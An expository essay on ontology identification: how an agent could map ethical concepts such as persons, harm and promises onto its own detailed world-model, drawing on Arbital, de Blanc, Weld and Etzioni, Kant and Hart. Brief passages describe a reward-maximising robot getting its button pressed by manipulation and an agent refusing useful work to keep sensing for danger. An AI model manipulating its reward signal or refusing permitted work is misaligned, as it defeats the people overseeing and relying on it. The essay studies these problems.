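# Finding a simpler world-model in which to interpret a more complex world

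## What the problem is and the terms used to state it

An ethical law states what an agent must, may or must not do. People write such laws in terms of familiar things and events, like persons, promises, thefts and injuries, but the agent's data may include none of these. The agent receives a sequence of raw inputs, such as pixels or bits, and may predict them with a model whose parts are particles, numbers in a large array, or something no person has ever inspected. Unless the agent can interpret this detailed model in terms of the simpler world-model the law assumes, it cannot tell when the law applies.

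Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning and acting systems, have discussed this problem since about 2011, mostly under the name *ontology identification*. The term means finding what a given concept corresponds to in a model whose form nobody knew in advance. An *ontology* here is the set of things, properties and relations that a model treats as existing. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Pärnpuu (2016) distinguishes the two senses at the start of *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu.

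### A law about corners for a player who has only numbers

A number game shows the problem at a size where it has an exact answer. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, no number may go twice, and the first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, designed the game and called it "number scrabble", as Waszek (2023) notes in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*. Now write the nine numbers in a square:

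```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, every column and both diagonals sum to 15, and no other three of the nine numbers do. A player who holds three numbers that sum to 15 therefore holds a line in the square, so the game is the same as noughts and crosses. Suppose someone who thinks in grids makes a law that players must never take a corner. The corners hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a player who has only the numbers can obey the law perfectly as "never take an even number", without ever having seen a grid.

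That example depended on being given the square, which nobody supplies in real cases. In this game, though, players can rebuild it from the eight winning triples alone (4-5-6, 3-5-7, 2-5-8, 1-5-9, 3-4-8, 2-6-7, 2-4-9 and 1-6-8). The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen*, a set of notes from a mathematics class, records how students did so. The number 5 lies in four triples, just as the centre cell lies in four lines. Each even number lies in three, like a corner, and each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 lies in two, like the middle of a side. If 5 goes in the centre and 1 in the middle of any side, 9 has to go opposite 1. If 3 then goes in the middle of one of the remaining sides, 7 has to go opposite 3. The number 2 shares triples with both 7 and 9, so it belongs in the corner between them, and the other corners can be filled in the same way.

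The reconstruction can't determine how the grid is rotated or reflected, because the triples fit equally well under all eight symmetries of a square. This doesn't affect the rule "Never take a corner", which forbids the same four numbers in every version. But "Never take the top-left corner" forbids 2 in the square above and 4, 6 or 8 in others, and no amount of play could settle which number the lawgiver meant.

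The match with noughts and crosses can also break, for example if the winning sum changes from 15 to 16. There are still eight winning triples, but no number lies in four of them, so the game has no centre and no arrangement turns it into noughts and crosses. A player who had learned "corner" as "even number" still has four forbidden moves, but one who had learned it as "number in exactly three winning triples" now has six (3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9). The two readings gave the same forbidden moves until the rules changed, and nothing in the original law favours one over the other.

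An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its ontology changes and its goal or law is no longer well defined. Pärnpuu gives the human example of a devout Christian who takes her duties from the Ten Commandments and then stops believing in God. She may still want to help the poor, but she has to find a new basis for that duty in the world as she now understands it. The thesis credits a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc with first defining the problem for artificial agents.

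### Three levels and the map between them

The *sensory stream* is the sequence of raw inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, … that the agent receives, such as camera frames. The *detailed model* is whatever the agent uses to predict that stream, with states written z. The *simple ontology* is the ontology in which somebody stated the law, and a state s of it might be "Anna is unhurt and Ben has kept his promise". A *grounding map* g takes states of the detailed model, or histories of input, to states of the simple ontology.

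With a grounding map, the agent can apply a law by following a routine. It considers an action, predicts the state z that would follow, computes s = g(z), and checks s against the law. In the number game, z might be "this player holds 2 and 5". The square is g, so s is "this player holds a corner and the centre".

The middle level is there because the stream does not fully determine the world. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values depend on human world-models, explains this for an ideal reasoner. Such a reasoner's model consists mostly of *latent variables*, which are quantities included to explain observations but never observed themselves. Trees, people and atoms are all latent in this sense. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. Two scenes can also produce the same pixels but differ in the respect that matters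 to a law, as when the same expression is a happy person's smile in one scene and a grimace in the other.

Even with a full list of particle positions, the agent would still have to work out which arrangements count as a person. People valued one another's happiness long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and they still do not care about molecules as such. Many states z will map to the same s. For others the map may have no value to return, since some of the things in a simple ontology may not exist. *The Pointers Problem* discusses what an assistant should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts, and Pärnpuu gives the example of a system ordered to find the sister of a man who has no sister.

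### Not knowing the world, and not knowing the model

An agent's designers can lack a grounding map because of two different gaps in knowledge. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, distinguishes them using the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article uses this goal because the definition looks precise and involves no dispute about values.

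The designers may not know what the world is made of, which the article calls "unknown substrate". For example, a carbon atom can be defined as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, but then "proton" needs a definition too. If protons are defined in terms of quarks, quarks may themselves be made of something else. A definition that relies on the physics of its day can be no more accurate than that physics.

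The other gap, "unknown representation", is that the designers know what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model. Suppose the model represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. A few lines of code could count the diamond by looking for type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects. Without a guaranteed format, the designers don't know what the code should look for, even if the model still contains every atom in its right place.

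Arbital uses AIXI to illustrate the difficulty. AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about its inputs. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the next inputs. If the agent has a webcam, people can understand the program's output, which is predicted webcam bits, but they have no general method for understanding anything else in the program. In the article's deliberately extreme example, the best predictor might simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and tries to forecast the bits, so any "diamond" in that program would be a thought in a simulated being's head.

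Of the two gaps, unknown representation will probably cause trouble sooner. A realistic agent would think about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics and about atoms when doing chemistry, rather than tracking every atom all the time. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it discovered new physics. The new representation alone would be enough to break a grounding map written for the old one.

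The extent of this problem depends on where the detailed model comes from. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) contrasted Google's self-driving car at the time with an imagined company server that learns a model of the relationships among billions of customers. Human engineers mostly designed the car's model of roads, signals, pedestrians and cyclists, so they could write "wait for the cyclist to pass" directly into it, using the model's own terms. No person designed the server's model or could hold it in mind, so Hibbard concluded that nobody could build the same kind of detailed safeguard into it.

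A commenter on the Arbital article raised a serious objection to stating the problem through diamonds, arguing that it arises only for designers who write a description of diamond directly into a fixed model of the world, which everyone agrees is a dead end. In the commenter's view, an agent that learned from its perceptions what a word refers to could keep using the same learning mechanism after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about the referent would shift along with its other beliefs. The objection is strong against hand-written definitions but weaker against the general problem, because a mechanism that learns what "person" refers to from a history of inputs is itself a grounding map, and it may find only things that look like persons on camera. The commenter also granted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the real world, but thought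 diamonds were a strange way to describe it.

### Three neighbouring problems

Choosing the right law is a separate problem from finding its terms in the agent's model. Someone could be certain that an agent should never break a promise and still not know how to find promises in that model. The diamond goal raises no moral question, yet diamonds are just as hard to find in the model. *The Pointers Problem* holds that the pointers are the conceptually hard part of "pointers to values".

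Vagueness is harder to separate from the problem. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so it is unclear whether a lattice of it counts as diamond. Similarly, people could have a complete and agreed description of a chimpanzee's brain and still not know whether a chimpanzee is a person. Arbital suggests isolating the formal part of the problem, for instance by asking how an agent would find carbon in a world where carbon had only one isotope. That helps, but the separation is incomplete because a grounding map will often decide borderline cases that the people who wrote the law had left open. For example, anyone who rewrites "person" as a condition on regions of the brain also decides whether chimpanzees count, whether or not they meant to.

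The third neighbouring problem is simplifying for speed. Simon called two representations informationally equivalent when an algorithm can translate each into the other, and he held that they could still differ in which operations they make fast. Waszek reads him as saying that a form of representation is just the set of operations it makes fast. A list of numbers and a marked grid are informationally equivalent for anyone who has the square, and the grid only saves arithmetic. Someone who simplifies to save computation may also pick any categories that predict well with little computation, as a forecaster replaces molecules with air pressure. An agent that must follow a law cannot choose its categories, because the law has already fixed them. A faster computer would not help either, since the diamond-making agent has unlimited computing power by stipulation and still has no way to find the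 diamonds.

### Measures of information and simplicity

Several proposals for building a grounding map use a few ideas from probability and information theory, and one example illustrates most of them. A bag holds two coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. Someone draws one at random, keeps it hidden, and tosses it twice. The coin's identity is a latent variable.

Two quantities X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if learning X does not change the probability of Y for anyone who already knows Z. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). Given coin A, the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For someone who does not know which coin it is, each toss has an even chance of heads, but the chance of two heads is 0.41 rather than 0.25, because a head on the first toss is evidence for coin A.

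*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits and is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and coin A has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Knowing which coin is in play therefore reduces an observer's uncertainty about the next toss from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, then D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It is zero only when the two are the same, and infinite if Q assigns zero probability to something that can happen under P. The order matters, since treating coin A as a fair coin gives a divergence of about 0.53 bits per toss, while treating a fair coin as coin A gives about 0.74. The same formula measures how far two quantities are from independence. If P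 is the true joint distribution of the two tosses and Q is the product of their individual distributions, the divergence is about 0.32 bits for someone who does not know which coin is being tossed, and zero for someone who does.

The last idea is a preference for hypotheses with short programs, which makes Occam's razor exact. Each hypothesis is written as a computer program, and a program of n bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If a program of 100 bits and one of 110 bits fit the data equally well, the shorter has 1,024 times the weight of the longer. Lengths depend on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program for any given output by at most a fixed number of bits. The weight depends only on the length of the whole program, so a program gets no bonus for containing a part that corresponds to persons or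 to diamond.

### The Game of Life

The Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970, is useful here because its substrate is completely known. It is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each with eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells update at once at every step. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

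Some patterns of cells behave like objects. The *glider* has five live cells, and after four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal:

```
step 0        step 4
. # . .       . . . .
. . # .       . . # .
# # # .       . . . #
. . . .       . # # #
```

Only one of the cells that were live at step 0 is live at step 4, but anyone watching the grid will say that a single thing has moved. They have *re-identified* the glider. To re-identify something is to recognise it as the same individual as before, or as another case of the same concept.

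The rules have no term for gliders, so a law such as "never destroy a glider" needs a grounding map from grids of cells to gliders. That map is easy to write in this universe. A lone glider has sixteen possible forms (four phases of its motion in each of four directions), and a program that can read the grid can search for those forms with dead cells around them. But if the agent has instead learned to predict a few cells with a model in its own format, someone who knows the sixteen forms still doesn't know where in that model to look.

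## Whether every ethical law depends on locating its concepts in the world

Someone daunted by the problem of grounding maps might try to avoid it by choosing a different law. Perhaps only laws about consequences need such a map, and laws about duties or motives do not. Perhaps an agent could simply follow the law "ask a person first". The argument that no choice of law gets around the problem has four steps:

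1. An ethical law contains general terms, such as "person", "kill" or "promise", that refer to kinds of things or events.
2. To follow the law, an agent has to settle whether the act it is considering falls under those terms.
3. The agent knows the act and its surroundings only through its inputs and the model it uses to predict them.
4. So something has to lead from the inputs or the model to a verdict on whether the terms apply, and that is a grounding map.

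The word "follow" matters in the second step. A rock has never told a lie, but it has not followed a law against lying. A lawnmower that stops whenever its blade meets resistance comes closer to following a law against injuring feet. It has no model of feet, but its designer worked out which physical conditions go with a foot under the blade and built the grounding map into a switch that responds to them.

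The last step could easily become trivial, because any machine that behaves differently in different conditions sorts its inputs somehow, and anyone could call that sorting a map of something. For the argument to work, the sorting must match the law's terms. The agent doesn't need any idea of persons or promises as such, just as the player in the number game needed no idea of a corner.

*Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) describes two forms that an agent's ethical knowledge could take. It could be a complete list of situations, each paired with every response that would be ethical in it, or a sentence that is true of exactly those pairs. Only the sentence would let the agent judge new cases and explain its judgements. Nobody could write out the list, and Bennett and Maruyama think that nobody could write the sentence either,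 so they want the agent to infer it from examples. But the examples are also descriptions in some language, and Bennett and Maruyama point out that their scheme assumes the symbols in this language already have some connection to the real world.

### What different laws require the agent to find

| Law | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|
| Minimise suffering | Every being that can suffer, and how much each would suffer after each available action |
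| Do not kill | Living persons, deaths, and which deaths the agent's own act would cause |
| Do not lie | What a sentence means, who will take it as an assertion, and whether the agent's own model contradicts it |
| Do nothing to people without their consent | What each person agreed to, whether they understood it, and whether the agreement still stands |
| Keep promises | A past act of promising, what it covered, who received it, and any release since |
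| Be kind | Someone whose good is at stake, and the agent's own motive |

The law about suffering depends the most on locating its concepts in the world. It covers beings the agent has never sensed, and it requires the agent to compare possible futures. A perfect detector of distressed faces would not be enough, because the agent would have to run it on predicted camera frames and would still miss everyone who suffers off camera.

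A duty such as "do not kill" also depends on locating concepts in the world, even though it concerns only the agent's own acts, because whether an act is a killing depends on its effect. The same pull of a trigger may kill someone or do nothing, depending on whether the gun is loaded and whether anyone is standing in front of it.

A law against lying depends on locating concepts in the world, even though a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. To tell whether "Ben is unhurt" would be a lie, the agent has to know whether its model contradicts that sentence. A model made of particles or unlabelled numbers contains no sentence to compare with it, so the agent needs a grounding map for Ben and for injury. Because the agent could lie about anything it talks about, the law requires a map for its whole vocabulary, while a law against killing requires one for only a few terms.

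Consent depends on facts that may not be visible in a scene. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, consider a pedestrian who steps into the road to catch a bus and a bystander who pulls her back by force from a car she has not noticed. They treat each action as a plan that includes the person's reasons. The pedestrian plans to cross if she wants to catch the bus, the stop is across the road and no cars are coming. The bystander plans to hold her back if a car is coming and she is about to cross. On their principle, one person's plan respects another's autonomy if the two actions are compatible, or if the reasons for them cannot both hold. Crossing and being held back are incompatible, but "no cars are coming" and "a car is coming" cannot both be true, so the bystander has not violated her autonomy. If she had meant to cross whatever the traffic, the same act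 by the bystander would need a different analysis. An agent that applies this principle has to identify people's reasons in its data as well as their movements.

Even a law about what kind of agent one should be depends on locating its concepts in the world. Kindness, for example, is directed at someone. An agent that could identify its own motives perfectly, but could not tell who was in need, would have no occasion to act on them.

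### Asimov's First Law, written in logic

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, analyzes only the part about injury and finds that a machine would have to perceive what a human being is, how humans are injured, and what injures them.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already put part of the law into a form that a planning program could check. Their example is a software agent whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and which does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. To prevent this they defined a constraint called *dont-disturb*. Let C be a logical sentence, W₀ a description of the world at the start, and Wⱼ a description of it after the agent's jth action. A plan satisfies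 dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

```
if W₀ implies Cθ, then Wⱼ implies Cθ
```

The agent must therefore never make C false of anything it was true of at the start, though it need not repair violations that already existed. For the disk, C is "f is on tape or f is a file". When the planner considers deleting paper.tex, it works out that this would break the constraint unless the file is on tape. Weld and Etzioni's planner can respond to such a threat in four ways: establish that the effect already held at the start, prevent the condition that triggers the effect, make the constraint true in some other way, or give up the action. The first two are unavailable here because paper.tex exists at the start and deleting it removes it unconditionally, so the planner must either archive the file first or leave it alone.

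They also defined a weaker constraint, *restore*, for tidiness, such as recompressing files after use. It only has to hold at the end of the plan, and it gives way to the user's goal, whereas dont-disturb overrides the goal.

This formalisation shows how to check a description of the world against a law. It takes the description as given, because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state. That assumption is reasonable on a computer, where the operating system keeps a record of which files exist. Their other example is a construction robot that fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. There is no such record of hazards on a highway, so somebody would first have to connect "hazard" to the robot's sensor data.

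Weld and Etzioni left this problem open, ending by asking how to weaken the assumption of complete information. They also noted that the First Law's clause about inaction would be especially troublesome without that assumption, because an agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time sensing in case it could prevent some danger somewhere.

### Making "harm" recognisable

The First Law also needs a meaning for "harm". Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, call the word notoriously vague and report one attempt to define it as a significant loss of utility. An agent using that definition would have to look for utilities in its model instead of harms. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), none of the definitions philosophers have proposed can deal with the many examples in the literature. A shorter version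 of the paper adds that most of these definitions involve causation but none uses causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on others. The paper proposes a definition that does. This definition may well be better, but an agent can't use it until something connects its variables to the agent's own model.

Others have tried to split harm into smaller parts that a machine could track. Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, start from verbs like "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which describe a mechanism and imply that the result is bad. Human analysts, helped by large language models, list the objects, properties and conditions that a system would need to watch for with each verb. To track puncturing, for instance, a machine might need to find sharp objects, skin, and enough force to push one through the other. "Sharp" and "skin"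 are easier to find than "harm" because they refer less to anyone's interests. But they are still terms in a simple ontology, and the machine needs a map for each of them.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much difficulty the map adds. Its tests are based on accounts of real injuries treated in American hospitals. In one test, models read a short scenario, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and picked the most likely injury from four options. In another, they watched generated videos, 5 to 10 seconds long, of a safe situation becoming unsafe. The three leading models of September 2025 averaged 92.3% at recognising the injury from text. On video, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy was 27 points lower and GPT-5's was 40 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less.

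Much of the grounding is already done in a written scenario, because it contains the words "pill" and "mouth". The video contains only moving pixels, so the gap between the text and video scores roughly measures how much the words helped. The measure is rough because the two tests used different scenarios, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, so the scores cover cases where people find the concept easy to apply.

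### A law with no concepts in it

Some moral philosophers hold that the basic ethical law is purely formal. In Immanuel Kant's version, one should act only on a maxim, or personal principle of action, that one could will as a universal law. This law doesn't mention concepts such as "person", "promise" or "harm", so it might seem to apply without our having to locate any concepts in the world.

Kant himself thought that applying the moral law was a problem, and he discussed it in the section of *The Critique of Practical Reason* on the "Typic" of practical judgement. For a concept like cause, he explains, the imagination has a procedure, called a schema, that exhibits the concept in experience. Moral goodness has no schema because nothing that people sense corresponds to it, yet the actions they have to judge are events in the world of sense. His solution is to use the form of a law of nature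 as a stand-in, or "type", for the moral law. One imagines that the proposed action happened by a law of nature, in a world one belonged to, and asks whether one could will that. His examples are deceiving others whenever it seems advantageous, ending one's life when thoroughly weary of it, and being indifferent to other people's needs.

Kant worried about the gap between freedom and nature, which an agent would face even with a perfect grounding map. He left the physical side of an action to theoretical reason. His examples still show where concepts enter a formal law. An agent can test the maxim "I deceive people when it benefits me" without knowing much about the world, but it can't apply the result until it knows which of its acts would deceive someone.

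Kim and colleagues turned this kind of test into modal logic, a logic with symbols for what is possible. Suppose that agent a wants an item on display in a shop and can get away with stealing it. Write C(a) for those reasons and A(a) for the theft. The plan passes only if

```
◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )
```

Here P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and ⇒ₓ means that x takes the reasons to justify the action. So a must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have this plan while a's own reasons still hold and a steals. If everyone stole on these grounds, shops would install security and a could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. Similarly, an ambulance driver's plan to use the siren on every trip, emergency or not, fails if other drivers would come to ignore sirens.

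In both cases the test comes from ethics, but the result depends on facts about shopkeepers or drivers. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners what they would do. They add that even "Thou shalt not kill" requires someone to know the relevant facts. The formal law is more demanding than a plain ban on theft, because the agent has to recognise its own act as stealing and also predict a world in which everyone with the same reasons steals.

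### Cases that the rule does not settle

Legal rules have borderline cases too, just as the word "person" does with chimpanzees. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature "open texture". He thought it unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and he held that judges have to make a choice in doubtful cases.

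Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with the case of a military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is in perfect working order and is a vehicle by any physical test, yet many people would doubt that the rule was meant to exclude it. An agent whose map identified vehicles accurately, but only by their physical features, could therefore still misapply the rule. Hart's and Fuller's cases don't refute the argument, but its second step requires too much. It should require only that the agent either settle whether the act falls under the law's terms or recognise that the question is open and have some policy for such cases.

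Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a deeper doubt in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit his understanding of the instruction as well as they fit his teacher's. A further rule for interpreting the instruction would not help, because he could misunderstand that too.

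Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, connect this regress to ethical rules for machines. A rule against taking goods from a shop without paying applies only in shops, so an agent first has to recognise that it is in one. They write that "it's rules all the way down", because recognising a shop from a visual field takes many more rules, most of which people apply without noticing.

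A program doesn't interpret its own instructions. At the bottom is a mechanism that simply runs, as in the lawnmower's switch, so the regress doesn't make a grounding map impossible. It would if the map had to be a rule that the agent consults and interprets. But the pupil's mechanism also ran smoothly and gave the wrong continuation, so something outside the agent has to fix which continuation is right. Following Wittgenstein, Seo and Thorson look for that standard in a community of language users who can correct one another, and they worry that for ethical rules there may be no community that everyone accepts as the judge.

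### Laws about the agent's own signals and states

Some laws don't require the agent to locate concepts in the world, because they refer only to things it can access directly. "Never send more than two amps to the arm's motor" is a law about outputs, and the agent can obey it by comparing two numbers. Such a law may protect people, but only because an engineer has worked out how much current could make the arm hurt someone.

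Many rules that sound like this are in fact about the world. Jindal and colleagues gave models a robot's operating limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that met those limits. The limits describe the robot's own body, but applying them requires judging the objects' weights and shapes by sight. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across the models they tested.

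A law can also refer only to the agent's inputs. For example, the agent might receive a number through a reward channel at every step and have a law to make those numbers as high as possible. AIXI has a goal of this kind. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, points out that such a goal avoids ontological crises entirely. The set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about atoms or quantum fields, so the goal is always well defined.

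De Blanc nevertheless found the approach unsatisfactory. People build agents because they care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He wanted the agent's goal to contain the information about what matters, rather than leaving it in an external system that the agent might try to manipulate. Suppose a nurse presses a button whenever a patient seems comfortable, and the robot's law is to maximise presses. The robot needs no concept of comfort because the nurse supplies it. The law can fail if she misjudges the patient's comfort or if the robot finds another way to get the button pressed.

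Laws about internal states are harder to classify. "Keep your probabilities summing to 1" is purely formal and needs no map, though few people would call it an ethical law. "Bear nobody malice" is more plausibly ethical, but it does need a map. If the agent's mind is a large array of numbers, no label marks the part that is malice, so someone has to find it there just as they would have to find diamond. Malice also involves wanting something bad to happen to someone, so the map has to cover persons and harms too.

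### A law to ask a human

Instead of writing ethical concepts into the agent, designers might have it consult a person before doing anything questionable. This is an improvement because a person already knows what promises and injuries are, so the agent needs far fewer concepts of its own, though it still needs some.

An agent that asks people for permission has to find a person to ask and describe the case well enough for that person to judge it, which means translating its detailed model into words or pictures. A cleaning robot that asks "May I throw away the papers on the desk?" may get a yes from someone who would have said no if the robot had mentioned the signed will among them. A robot whose model doesn't separate wills from other paper can't know that it has left anything out. And an agent that asks only when it is unsure will never ask about the cases in which it is confident but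 its map is wrong.

An agent that must defer to people also has to know whose answer counts. Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey human beings, but Hedlund and Persson note that it does not specify which ones. They considered a version for people who develop algorithms and found that it left open whether an algorithm should obey its developer or its user. To exclude hackers, they changed "humans" to "authorized humans", but warned that hackers are good at hiding what they do. Authorisation is a social status, which an agent cannot observe directly, just as it cannot observe a promise. Similarly, to follow a law to consult the programmers, an agent must be able to identify them, even after staff have left or an intruder has taken over someone's account.

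Designers could avoid that search by defining the programmers as whoever types at a certain terminal. The law would then refer only to the agent's inputs, and de Blanc's objection would apply, because input from the terminal is a proxy for what the programmers want.

### If there are no laws, only cases

Moral particularists would reject the first step of the argument. They deny that morality consists of general principles, mainly because they think the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, argues that the pleasure an act gives someone is often a reason to do it, but not when the pleasure is a sadist's. If that is right, no finite list of principles captures what a good judge knows, and a claim about every ethical law may have no laws to describe.

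Kim and colleagues reply briefly that particularists readily grant that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based theory need not be one-size-fits-all. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a particularist can accept that people use rules as rough guides and still hold that good judgement doesn't require them.

A better reply is that judging case by case also requires grounding. To recognize that this pleasure is a sadist's, a judge has to see that one person is suffering and another is enjoying it. Particularism makes the task larger, because the designers have no law to supply a list of concepts to look for and can't say in advance which features will matter in the next case.

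A particularist could respond that a skilled judge takes in the whole case at once and needs no list. An agent might then learn to classify its inputs as "permissible" or "wrong" without any concepts in between. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes tests that come close to this, in which a model sees a scene and an instruction and judges whether the instruction is desirable, with or without a written set of rules. Such an agent still needs a grounding map, but the map outputs only a verdict.

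An agent that judges acts without a simple ontology of persons and promises partly supports the particularist's view, but it doesn't give people reasons they can check. If an agent forbids an act because it "breaks a promise to Anna", people can check whether there was a promise, whereas if it outputs only "wrong", they can check only the verdict.

### How much of the claim is true

Taken literally, the claim that every ethical law depends on a grounding map is false, because an agent could follow the law "Do nothing at all" without one, by never sending a signal to any of its motors. Someone could adopt this law on moral grounds, out of a horror of doing harm. Similarly, an agent with one loudspeaker could keep a vow of silence by never sending a signal to it.

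An ethical law depends on locating its concepts in the world if its terms refer to something beyond the agent's own signals and the formal properties of its internal states. For such a law, something has to sort cases correctly, though it may be a designer's switch or a nurse's judgement instead of the agent's own model. Almost every law people have seriously proposed is of this kind, because people usually want laws for their effects on someone.

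A map only has to separate cases that get different verdicts under the law, so some laws need finer sorting than others. The verdict under a law against killing is the same whether the victim is Anna or Ben, so a map for that law can treat the two as interchangeable. A map for a law about keeping promises has to distinguish them, because repaying Ben does not keep a promise to repay Anna.

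## What it takes for a simpler world to be present in a more detailed one

A grounding map can classify every present state correctly and still mislead an agent about the future. Persons, promises and injuries follow regularities, such as that wounds heal and that people who receive a promise make plans that depend on it. Anyone who reasons about a law in these terms expects the same regularities to hold in the agent's detailed model. If they don't, the map applies the word "injury" to something that doesn't behave like one.

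### Two routes to the same state

Let F be the rule that takes the detailed model from one state to the next, and let f be the corresponding rule for the simple world. The simple world is present in the detailed one, under a map g, if every detailed state z satisfies

```
g(F(z)) = f(g(z))
```

On the left side of the equation, the detailed world runs for one step and g then simplifies the result. On the right, g simplifies the starting state and the simple world then runs for one step. If the two sides are equal, simplifying and running commute.

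The number game passes this test. Suppose a player who holds 2 takes 5. Someone can make the move in numbers and then translate the result into the grid, or translate the 2 into a corner first and then take the centre. Either way, the player ends up with a corner and the centre. If the equation holds for every step, it also holds for any number of steps.

A suitable f exists exactly when, for any two detailed states that g maps to the same simple state, g also maps their successors to the same simple state as each other. So anyone who can run the detailed model can test a map without knowing f in advance. But this test is too weak by itself, because a map that sends every detailed state to a single simple state passes it. The map must also keep apart the states that the law distinguishes. Even then, one may object that such maps are too easy to find.

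When chance is involved, the condition applies to probabilities. A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. A grouping of the states is *lumpable* if, for any groups A and B, all the states in A have the same total probability of moving into B. The groups then form a smaller Markov chain.

Computer scientists use *bisimulation* to compare two systems without treating either as the simpler one. It pairs states of the two systems so that paired states look the same from outside, and any step from one can be matched by a step from the other, with the resulting states also paired. For example, two drinks machines might each take a coin and serve tea or coffee. After taking the coin, the first lets the customer choose, while the second has already picked a drink at random. Both can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and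 "coin, coffee", so their possible sequences don't distinguish them. But they are not bisimilar, because after the coin only the first machine still offers both drinks.

In a *decision process*, the probabilities also depend on what an agent does. A *homomorphism* of decision processes therefore needs a second map, h, which translates actions and may translate them differently in different states. For every detailed state z, action a and simple state s′, it requires

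```
P(next state maps to s′ | z, a) = p(s′ | g(z), h(z, a))
```

In noughts and crosses, for example, the simple action "take the corner opposite your opponent's" means taking 8 if the opponent holds 2, but taking 6 if the opponent holds 4. The usual definition also requires both processes to give the same rewards. For an agent under a law, the law's verdicts must match instead of the rewards. The agent can then plan in the simple world and translate the plan into the detailed one without changing its chance of breaking the law.

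### A grouping that works for an observer and fails for a chooser

A system might have four states, grouped into "safe" (1 and 2) and "harm" (3 and 4), where harm is permanent. If states 1 and 2 each lead to harm with probability 0.3, the grouping is exact. State 1 may lead only to state 3 when harm occurs, and state 2 only to state 4, but that makes no difference to a law that only forbids harm. In the simple world, "safe" turns into "harm" with probability 0.3 at each step, so the chance of still being safe after three steps is 0.7³, or about 34%.

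If the probability of harm is instead 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, the grouping is no longer lumpable, but an observer might never notice. When the system is equally likely to be in either state, the probability of harm is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3, as before.

Even for an observer, the 0.3 rule lasts only if the mixture of states stays even. If systems that stay safe also stay in the same state, more survive in state 1 than in state 2, so after one step about 64% of the survivors are in state 1, and the risk at the next step falls to about 24%. If the survivors instead split evenly between the two states after every step, the 0.3 rule holds indefinitely. Mathematicians call a chain *weakly lumpable* when a grouping works for some starting mixtures but not for all.

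An agent that can choose its state can immediately change the mixture. If it always picks state 2, it faces a 50% chance of harm at every step, so its chance of still being safe after three steps is 12.5% instead of 34%.

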